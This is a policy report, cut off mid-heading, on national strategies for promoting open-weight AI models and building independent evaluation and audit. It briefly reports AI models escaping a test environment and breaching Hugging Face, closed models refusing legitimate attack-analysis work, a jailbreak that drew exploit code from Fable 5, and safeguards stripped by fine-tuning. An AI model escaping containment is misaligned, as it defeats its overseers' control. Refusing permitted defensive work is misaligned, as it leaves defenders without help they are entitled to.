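# National strategies for backing open AI models abroad and building independent inspection and evaluation

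## Open models and outside testing: the background

An open AI model is one that anyone can download, while a closed model is available only over the internet, on its developer's terms. Several governments now treat open models as part of national strategy. Some want their own country's models used around the world, and others mainly want capable models that no foreign company can switch off. Governments also want someone other than the developer to check what AI models do before hospitals and banks depend on them. Support for open models is connected to outside testing because anyone who downloads a model can examine it, up to a point, and because nobody can recall the model if the examination finds something bad.

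### Weights, and how much of a model a developer can publish

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in text as short pieces called tokens and predict the next token. Nearly all of what a model can do comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of tokens, until the model's predictions come close to the real text. The developer ends up with a very large file of weights and a fairly short program that uses them to compute predictions, and anyone who has both can run and alter the model.

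Running an open model requires memory above all. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, explain that for each new token a machine has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor, which on a home computer often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, fits in the memory of an ordinary computer. The largest open models have a few trillion weights. At one byte each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and only an organisation with a cluster of specialised chips can run a model of that size at a useful speed.

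Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model. Users send text to a service run by Anthropic or a licensed host and get text back. They can test as many outputs as they pay for, but they cannot see the weights, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the model. Most frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are closed in this way.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, offers the 2.8-trillion-weight model for download with a few lines of instructions for running it, under a licence that Moonshot wrote. A user with enough hardware can run the model privately, study its internal workings and train it further. But the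 weights do not show what text the model learned from, and nobody could repeat the training from them.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed for nearly two weeks before Moonshot released its weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on October 23 that Moonshot was selling the model as a service and had promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5. A model is open only once its developer has published the weights, so a government that counts on the next version being open is relying on the company to continue its past practice.

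A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation. The usual example is the Olmo family, from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Nemotron 3.5 Super, from the chipmaker Nvidia, comes closest among the newest releases. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Nvidia published "the vast majority of the data" with a detailed technical report. With all the data and code, an outsider can search the material the model was trained on and, in principle, retrain it from scratch, though few can afford to. Lee and his co-authors cite earlier work by Widder and others, who argue that even the most open release does little to widen participation while a handful of firms own the computing power.

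| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Olmo (Nemotron 3.5 Super comes close) |
| Run | Through the service only | On any machine large enough, within the licence | As for open-weight |
| Inspect | Outputs | Weights and any published code | Weights, code and training data |
| Alter | By instructions, and by whatever tuning the developer sells | By further training of any kind | As for open-weight |
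| Retrain from nothing | No | No | Yes, with enough chips |

Actual releases do not fit neatly into categories of openness. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that when Moonshot published its earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, it also released a technical report and some of the training infrastructure. Xiaomi, the phone maker, released some of the practice environments in which it trained its latest model, which Brand and Lambert call rare at that scale. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, while other developers write their own licence terms.

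In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read and change the source code. For AI models, it mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. A minister who announces support for "open-source AI" may therefore have promised much less than a fully open model, which an inspector would notice immediately.

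### Changing a model, copying it, and calling it back

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It adjusts the finished weights using far fewer examples than the original training, at a small fraction of the cost. Adaptation of this general kind lets a country without a large AI company have a model of its own. For example, Singapore's national AI programme built Sea-Lion V4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on top of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, as People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports. Fine-tuning can also change a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Users of open-weight models can often remove these safeguards easily, as Hedlin (2026) concedes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* while arguing for more such models.

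Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. The developer puts many questions to the existing model and trains the new one to give similar answers. This doesn't require the existing model's weights, so it works on closed models too. Closed developers generally forbid it, but Hedlin proposes that they sell American makers of open models the right to do it. Distillation also makes it harder to say which country a model comes from. Nvidia's Nemotron models are American, but Brand and Lambert point out that their training has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models, which are Chinese. A government that bans a foreign model and subsidises a domestic one has to decide how to treat a domestic model trained on a foreign model's outputs.

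A developer who finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can quickly patch it or shut the service down. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw the files and publish a better version, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working, as will models others have built from them. In its 2024 *Recommendations*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, warned that it may be impossible to remove a capability entirely from circulation once it has appeared in an open-weight model, so restrictions work best before release. Tests meant to influence the decision to release a model therefore have to be done beforehand.

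Some buyers want an open model because nobody can take it away from them. A bank or ministry with the weights on its own machines does not have to worry that a foreign supplier will raise the price, retire the model or obey an order to cut off service. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the French company's pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

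This independence is partial, because weights need software to run them. Much of the world's home and office use goes through llama.cpp, a free program. Lee and his co-authors studied 7,681 accepted changes to its code. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes in its first months and about 30% by 2026, as companies and a core team took over. The core team joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The program remains free, but a country with its own copy of the weights may still depend on a few firms elsewhere to keep them usable on new chips.

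### Evaluation, inspection and audit

Suppose a health ministry is choosing among three models to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes. It can check them in three ways, which people often conflate as "testing".

Evaluation means running a model on set tasks to measure what it can do or tends to do. The ministry might take 500 past cases, remove the patients' names, have each model write the letters, and ask physicians to count the missing allergies and wrong doses. The error rate on those 500 cases doesn't show why the errors happened, and it may not predict the error rate at a rural clinic whose notes look different.

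Inspection means examining a model's weights, data, code and documents. The ministry's engineers might search the training data for the medical exam questions behind a developer's advertised score, since a model trained on the answers will score well even if it is no good. They would also read the code that comes with the weights. The instructions on Moonshot's page, for instance, include a setting that lets code from the download run on the user's machine. This is common practice, but a hospital would still want someone to read the code first.

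In an audit, someone checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and gives an opinion. If a developer claims that it kept patient records out of the training data, or that it repairs reported security holes within 30 days, the auditor asks for evidence, compares it with the written requirement and reports whether the claim holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for such audits to cover the whole company, including how it guards its systems and makes safety decisions, because risk arises from more than the model. A company could fail its audit even if its model performs well, or pass even if the model performs poorly.

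The checks also differ by who runs them. A developer testing its own product is a first-party assessor. The customer is the second party, so the ministry's trial on 500 cases is a second-party evaluation, even if the ministry hires a contractor to run it. A third party is neither the developer nor its customer. It can be a university laboratory, a commercial testing firm, or a public body such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, or its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

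A third-party assessor is not necessarily independent. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that use their confidential information. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. Public testers have a similar problem. If a government pays for a model, buys it for its hospitals and then has its own institute test it, the institute is formally a third party but has little independence.

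How much assessors can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Assessors who use a model through a service see only its inputs and outputs. The developer may be able to see the test questions and may change the model during testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about a live AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Assessors who have the weights, which an open-weight release makes available to everyone, can keep a fixed copy, run it in private as often as they need, examine its internal computation, and fine-tune it to learn how easily its safeguards can be removed.

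Publishing a model's weights does not give auditors training logs, records of how computing power was allocated, minutes of safety decisions or interviews with staff. A company can publish its weights and disclose no more than a closed developer about why it thought the release was safe. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. With an open-weight model, a ministry can therefore run evaluations privately and repeat them, and can partly inspect the model, but an audit remains about as hard as before.

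Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. One more model that can write a convincing scam email adds almost none, while the first downloadable model that can break into a hospital's network unaided could add a great deal. In 2024, NTIA made marginal risk the test for restricting open weights, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule out future ones.

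### Who makes the capable open-weight models

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page from an independent testing firm, gives the Chinese model a score of 55 on an index combining ten tests, compared with a median of 27 for comparable models. Willison compared the score with those of closed models at the time: Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top score before. These scores show only where the models stood in late October. A better measure for policy is the capability lag, the time it takes an open-weight model to match a closed model's level of ability. In July, UK AISI put this lag at four to seven months for hacking skills.

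Moonshot has many Chinese rivals, and the lead changes quickly. On October 20 Brand and Lambert named Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro the top open model on the same index. Moonshot passed it three days later with a model that was at first available only as a service. DeepSeek's newest release, V4.1 Flash, has 552 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token, which keeps it cheap to run. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, in July and promised to open it. Zhipu makes the GLM models. People's Daily's November survey of China's open models also includes Tencent's Hy4 and LongCat-2.5 from Meituan, a food-delivery company that says it trained an earlier trillion-weight model entirely on Chinese chips.

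American companies returned to the competition over open models in October, when Meta published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. A day later the New York startup Reflection AI, which already had agreements with several US government agencies, released the weights of Beam, with 501 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). By the two companies' own figures, neither model matches the best Chinese ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step command-line work (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection is betting that customers will care more about the cost of a finished task, and that Beam needs fewer tokens to finish one. Nvidia, Google and OpenAI also publish open-weight models alongside their other business.

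Europe has one serious contender at this size, Mistral Large 4. Mistral trained the trillion-parameter model in Europe, released its weights in the autumn, and calls it the best open-weight model for coding.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the fullest count of who uses open models, tracking about 1,500 of them on Hugging Face. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models had 723 million, and European models had 163 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Of the new models that others built from open ones in February, 70% started from a Chinese model and 4% from a European one.

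Downloads are a crude measure. Every request for the files counts, including repeated requests from automated systems, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people counts only once. Models under 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of the total, so the figures mainly reflect demand for small models rather than the large ones at the top of the rankings. China's industry ministry gives a far larger number, over 10 billion downloads worldwide, for a later date and presumably for more platforms and more kinds of model. The direction is harder to dispute, because a different kind of source supports it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, of the scientific papers from 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up about 60% of that use.

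### The two halves of a strategy, and four views of it

A national strategy in this field has two parts. The first is to spread open models by funding them, buying them for government use and helping other countries adopt them. Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to pay for it if it meets set criteria. Hedlin would have Washington commit tens of billions of dollars to this. The second part is to build outside testing, which requires trained assessors, funding that does not come from the companies being tested, and rights of access.

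A country can have outside testing or widely used AI models without having both. Britain has one of the best-known public testing institutes, but it produced only one significant AI model in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to a count cited by Hedlin. Chinese companies have spread their models across the world without any comparable outside inspection of how they made them.

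People who have considered both open models and outside testing fall into roughly four camps. The first wants to promote its own country's open models abroad, because the world will build on some country's models and the supplier will gain influence and shape safety practices. The second sees open models as shared infrastructure, like roads or public software, that many countries should fund and none should own. The third opposes public support for the most capable open models, arguing that the state should not help release models that nobody can recall, especially when their safeguards are so easy to remove. The fourth would make public support for each model depend on the results of independent tests, a view that draws partly on NTIA's advice to gather evidence first and keep the option of restrictions.

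## The case for promoting a country's own open models abroad

Supporters argue that much of the world will build its software on open models, and that the country supplying those models will influence the technical standards, tools and chips used with them. They expect private companies to publish too few good open models because free downloads earn little. They conclude that a government that wants this influence should help its own companies make open models and find users for them abroad. American officials and companies have made this argument most fully, but it would also apply to any other country with a competitive model, especially China.

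### From free weights to national advantage

The claim that the world will build on open models has the most evidence behind it, which now includes some usage figures as well as download counts. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state-run newspaper, cites data from Vercel, an American company that routes software developers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models handled a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on August 22 and 54% on August 25, mainly because of several Chinese models. These figures cover only two days on one service whose customers can switch models easily, so the share elsewhere may well be lower. A US advisory body warned that "open model proliferation creates alternative pathways to AI leadership", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Presumably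 it meant that a country could lead by supplying the models everyone else builds on, even if another country had the best one.

The claim about influence depends on how much work it takes to switch models. Suppose an insurer in Nairobi builds a claims system on an open model. It fine-tunes the model on its own files, writes software around the model's output format, and trains its staff to spot the model's usual mistakes. When the same developer releases a new version, moving to it is much less work than moving to a rival. If thousands of companies are in the same position, toolmakers will support that family of models first. The White House made a cautious version of this claim in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, writing that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research" and therefore have geostrategic value.

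The link between open models and chip sales is weaker. The plan tries to strengthen it by selling them together. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the plan's proposed "full-stack" export packages, in which groups of American companies would offer hardware, models, software, applications and standards as one deal. But nothing ties an open model to its home country's chips once someone has downloaded it. How much influence wide adoption brings is a separate question and is hard to measure.

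The argument that companies underinvest in open models is standard economics. Training a large model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can sell access to the model and undercut the developer, because it has no training bill to recover. Much of the benefit goes to users, hosts and researchers who never pay the developer, so companies publish fewer open models than would be worth having. In July 2025, the Interconnects newsletter's *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* said few American open models existed because "there's not a lot of business value from releasing them". Its author, who had helped write the Allen Institute's advice to the White House on the plan, was mainly worried about fully open models, which academics need for research on how training works.

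A year later, Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) noted that investors still put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. It listed ways these companies could earn revenue, such as adapting models for particular customers, hosting them, and selling agents that carry out multi-step tasks. It cited Linux and Android as precedents for free software that supports very profitable businesses.

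Those precedents also show a limit to the underinvestment argument. A company will fund a free product if it sells something that goes with it. Google gives Android away because it earns money from advertising and app sales on the phones, and many of the companies that pay for work on Linux sell servers or cloud services. Nvidia sells chips, so it has a reason to publish Nemotron without a subsidy, and public money given to such a company might pay for a release that would have happened anyway. The argument is stronger for fully open models. A developer that publishes its training data shows rivals how it built the model and may invite copyright claims, and few companies sell enough of a related product to make up for that.

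### What the White House ordered

In the Action Plan, the White House said it wanted "leading open models founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to release a model and promised a "supportive environment". Its measures were modest. It proposed developing spot and forward markets for computing power, like those for commodities, because a startup that wanted a thousand AI chips at a good price often had to sign a contract for two or three years. It also proposed expanding the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics chips, data and access to models. Finally, it promised a new research plan and asked NTIA to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

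None of these measures funds a competitive open model. Interconnects welcomed the plan but pointed out that the research programme gives small amounts of computing power to many users, while training a leading model takes a large number of chips in one place. The measures are also almost entirely domestic. The parts of the plan aimed abroad are its export packages and an instruction to CAISI to test Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and publish the results "as appropriate".

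American policy has since treated open models unevenly. In August 2026 the White House published a 24-page national security technology strategy with 15 critical areas, including AI, which it divided into 12 subfields. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the document. However, the strategy's lists are not meant to be complete, and the White House science office was still due to publish a separate AI plan. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told AI companies that same month that the government might extend its voluntary pre-release reviews to open-weight models, which were then exempt.

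### The letter of July 2026

The best-known statement from industry is Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appeared with 25 signatories on July 24, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Three days later, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *China blows past America on AI* (2026) described the White House and Congress as weighing proposals to ban or severely limit models like Kimi K3. The letter was at least partly an attempt to stop those proposals.

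The signatories ask policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They oppose "premature restrictions on open models", but don't say when a restriction would no longer be premature. They also want the law not to restrict distillation, which they consider a normal technique, and to deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" through narrower legal and commercial rules. They don't say how to distinguish the two, which is what closed and open developers dispute.

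Most of the letter's case concerns benefits to the United States: cheaper AI for factories, hospitals and farms, more competition, and customers who are not locked in to one supplier. The letter never names China and contains almost nothing about users in other countries. Anyone who cites it in support of exporting American models has to make the argument about foreign users and China themselves.

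The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for products that can be recalled, but it works less well for open weights, which can't be, because the harm may be demonstrated only after release.

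Brookings illustrates the point about defenders with a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, it first tried two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. The company then made progress with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, in a compressed version prepared by Nvidia. The incident is evidence for having capable open models available, but it gives no particular reason for them to be American.

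Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models. It compares one to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. If American companies can match the best Chinese models, Brookings expects the world to adopt the American ones. On this view, adoption abroad depends mostly on the quality of the models, and the government's main job is to avoid penalising open developers at home. Hedlin has a much larger government role in mind, with tens of billions of dollars in purchase commitments.

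### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A bill in Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), would make the Commerce Department responsible for getting more people to use American open models, according to the long title given in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). A House subcommittee discussed a draft on June 30, and Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced the bill on August 27.

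The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from adopting American open models, work with American companies and startups, and develop policies to help them compete at home and abroad, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The office's summary lists no new funding.

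The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries". The risks it would cover include:

- exposure of Americans' personal and proprietary information
- weaknesses in supply-chain security
- inaccuracy and censorship
- poor safeguards against misuse
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

It would publish its findings, along with a comparison of the foreign models and "qualified" American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

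The sponsor's summary defines a "qualified" open model as one that US persons developed and made available, excluding models from "covered nations" or entities they control. The definition depends only on who made the model, not on its quality or safety. Nvidia's Nemotron would presumably qualify, even though its training relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. Mistral, a French company that signed the July letter, would get nothing from the bill because its models would not qualify, though they would not count as an adversary's either. A version of Qwen fine-tuned by an American startup would be hard to classify, because Alibaba did nearly all of the development.

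The subcommittee passed the bill on September 1, 2026. There is no sign that the full Energy and Commerce Committee, which must approve it next, has voted on it. Even bills that clear committee have been slow to advance. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

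### What the signatories sell

An obvious objection to this case is that the companies making it would profit from it. Nvidia sells the chips that run most large models. Dell sells servers, Microsoft and IBM sell cloud computing, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own shares in startups that benefit from cheap models. Meta, Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI make open models. Box, ServiceNow and Replit build products on other companies' models, so they gain when those models get cheaper. The original list also includes two nonprofits with a long history in open software, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

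A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 names. They include Amazon, AMD, Google, Intel and OpenAI, as well as Vercel, the source of the usage figures above, and Interconnects, the source of the underinvestment argument. Anthropic is on neither list.

Supporters can reply that their opponents have interests too. Brookings warns that if a handful of closed developers dominate American AI, they may capture their regulators and obtain rules that keep newcomers out. Supporters can also point out that OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. But signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to test a model before release, publish training data or accept an audit.

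The companies' commercial interest is a reason to judge each of their requests separately, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Shared datasets and evaluation frameworks would be useful to outsiders, including the companies' critics, no matter who asked for them. Public money for computing power would go largely to chipmakers and cloud companies, so the case for it needs evidence from someone else. Nvidia's interest also differs from the national one, because it can profit from the spread of open models whether they are American or Chinese. The version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used, for example, was in Nvidia's own number format, designed for its chips.

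### Whether other countries would believe it

The second objection is about how the policy would look abroad, because H.R. 10152 would have the same department promote American models and publish reports on the dangers of their rivals. Two days after the subcommittee vote, Global Times called this "blatant double standards". It said the American government would do better to collaborate than to keep "slapping risk labels on other countries' models". It also accused Washington of trying to build an exclusive American-led bloc, and said that China welcomes everyone.

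The newspaper's complaint about the bill is fair, though the newspaper is not neutral, because Chinese companies lead the market it wants Washington to leave alone. By the sponsor's description, the risk assessment covers only adversaries' models. American models appear only in the comparison of adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. If an American model lost its safeguards after an hour of fine-tuning, the bill would not require the department to report it. Brookings, which wants the United States to lead in open models, also finds "little to no supporting evidence" for the national security threats that people in Washington usually cite against Chinese models.

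There are two decent replies. The weights of both countries' models are public, so a laboratory in Brazil or India could rerun the department's tests and expose a biased result if the department published its methods as well as its findings. The sponsor's summary commits it only to publishing the findings. Congress could also amend the bill to put American models through the same risk assessment. That would cost little and make the reports far more useful to a foreign ministry choosing between the two countries' models, though some American companies might not like the results.

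Allies have another complaint, which fairer testing would not settle. Chatham House argued that the Action Plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China will supply with every layer of AI technology. It compared the aim to the long dominance of Microsoft Office, with American AI as "both the foundation and the garden walls" of the digital economy. Few countries could build comparable infrastructure themselves. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025, while the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's own projects together would supply perhaps 2% of global computing power in 2027. A government that downloads an American model for free might therefore still have to rent American chips to run it.

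Supporters can correctly answer that open weights leave buyers less dependent on the supplier than any other part of the package, since a ministry that falls out with its supplier keeps its copy. But this weakens the argument for spending public money, because a supplier has less influence over users who can easily leave. American officials will find it hard to promise foreign buyers independence while promising Congress influence over them. Chatham House saw an opportunity for countries like Britain to build their own products on American open models without upsetting their closest ally.

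## The case for open models as shared infrastructure

Most governments have no AI company that could supply the world, but many still want good open models to exist, mainly because no supplier can take back a model once a country has its own copy. People who see open models as shared infrastructure care much less about who made them. *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), from the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, presents openness as a "third way" for middle powers, meaning countries with strong technology sectors that can't match the United States or China.

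The case for joint funding is that governments, like companies, are tempted to underinvest in open models. Kenya can use a published model that Portugal paid for, so each government is tempted to wait for another to pay, and all of them end up with less than they would have funded together. The usual remedy is an agreement to share the cost.

In June 2026, the US government gave other countries a persuasive new reason to want their own copies of the weights.

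### The cutoff of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

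The government gave two reasons. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Officials also told Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

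Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the use of a hosted model as releasing the technology to a foreigner, though handing over the weights probably would count. A foreign government that bought a private copy of a closed American model to protect itself might therefore face a stronger legal obstacle than an ordinary subscriber. The export rules exempt widely disseminated software, which presumably helps open models. In July a Commerce official told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had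 not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 it withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

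Allied governments objected at once. Britain asked for an exemption at that week's G7 summit in France, and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy these companies' models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying "It is never a good idea to have one option." *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

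It is hard to know how long this anger will last. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the cutoff to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary at the time, saw European leaders call for their own data centres and even a "European internet". Yet Nolan reports that the EU still gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc.

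### How far the cutoff supports the case

The cutoff shows that Washington can get a hosted American model switched off everywhere within hours, without warning and on a contested reading of the law. Britain lost access even though it is an ally and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Washington has since drawn up a framework for advanced models, which was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the question of whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

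The episode is much weaker evidence of how badly a cutoff would hurt a country. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few hospitals or banks could have built anything important on it. A British MP complained that hospitals had lost access, but that doesn't show that patients lost care. Users could also switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. A long cutoff of every American model would be far more serious, but that hasn't happened.

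A country with open models keeps a working system during a cutoff, though it may still lose the best one. A clinic running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected on June 12. But open models would not have fully replaced what users lost. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and UK AISI put open models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills.

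Access to today's open weights also doesn't guarantee access to future ones. China, which makes most of the leading open models, is considering export controls of its own. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* warns that new licensing rules could reduce foreign access to future open-weight releases. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after Beijing announced the draft controls, so open releases have not stopped. But Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it only replaces one dependence with another. This risk of dependence is the best reason for governments to fund open models themselves instead of relying on whatever companies release.

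### What governments have paid for

Public programmes so far differ greatly in size and purpose. Some receive part of their support as GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip).

| Programme | Budget | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Open-Source AI Builder Fund | Computing worth over £500,000 (160,000 GPU-hours) | Tools for public services | Announced June 2026 |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Part of a national initiative with over 20 million GPU-hours a year | Fully open models with 8 and 70 billion weights | Released September 2025; free to download or use online |
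| OpenEuroLLM, EU | €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million from the EU | Open models for European languages | Three-year project, begun February 2025 |
| Current AI, international | $400 million pledged at launch; target of $2.5 billion over five years | Funding for open data, tools and other public-interest AI | Launched in Paris in February 2025 |
| Sea-Lion, Singapore | Part of a S$70 million national programme | Open models for Southeast Asian languages | Version 4 available |

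The British offer of 160,000 GPU-hours is by far the smallest, and a cluster of 1,000 chips would use it up in a week. The UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) describes it as help for the best projects from a weekend hackathon, along with mentoring and an advisory board of ten developers under 30. One winner, WaitWise, finds patients who have slipped through gaps in hospital waiting lists and drafts letters to them. This work is useful, but it produces applications, which Britain would still need to run on someone else's model.

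The UK government's *AI open access call* offers researchers and companies 50 times as much free computing power as this, up to 8 million GPU-hours. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports even greater demand, with startups applying for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Neither scheme is specifically for open models.

Apertus is the clearest example of a model built as public infrastructure. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the national supercomputing centre and published the data and code as well as the weights. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, describes how laboratories and cloud companies then pooled computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia to offer it free online. The two universities have since agreed to develop open models with Stanford,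 according to Digital Watch's *Stanford and Swiss institutes unite on open AI models*. But Apertus is small by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many weights as the larger version of Apertus.

OpenEuroLLM spreads its budget over about 20 universities, companies and computing centres. Current AI, backed by governments, foundations and companies including Google, has much more money, but it is a funder and did not set out to train a leading model. Singapore trained the first Sea-Lion models from scratch in 2023, then switched to adapting other developers' models, including Alibaba's Qwen.

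### The objection to national models

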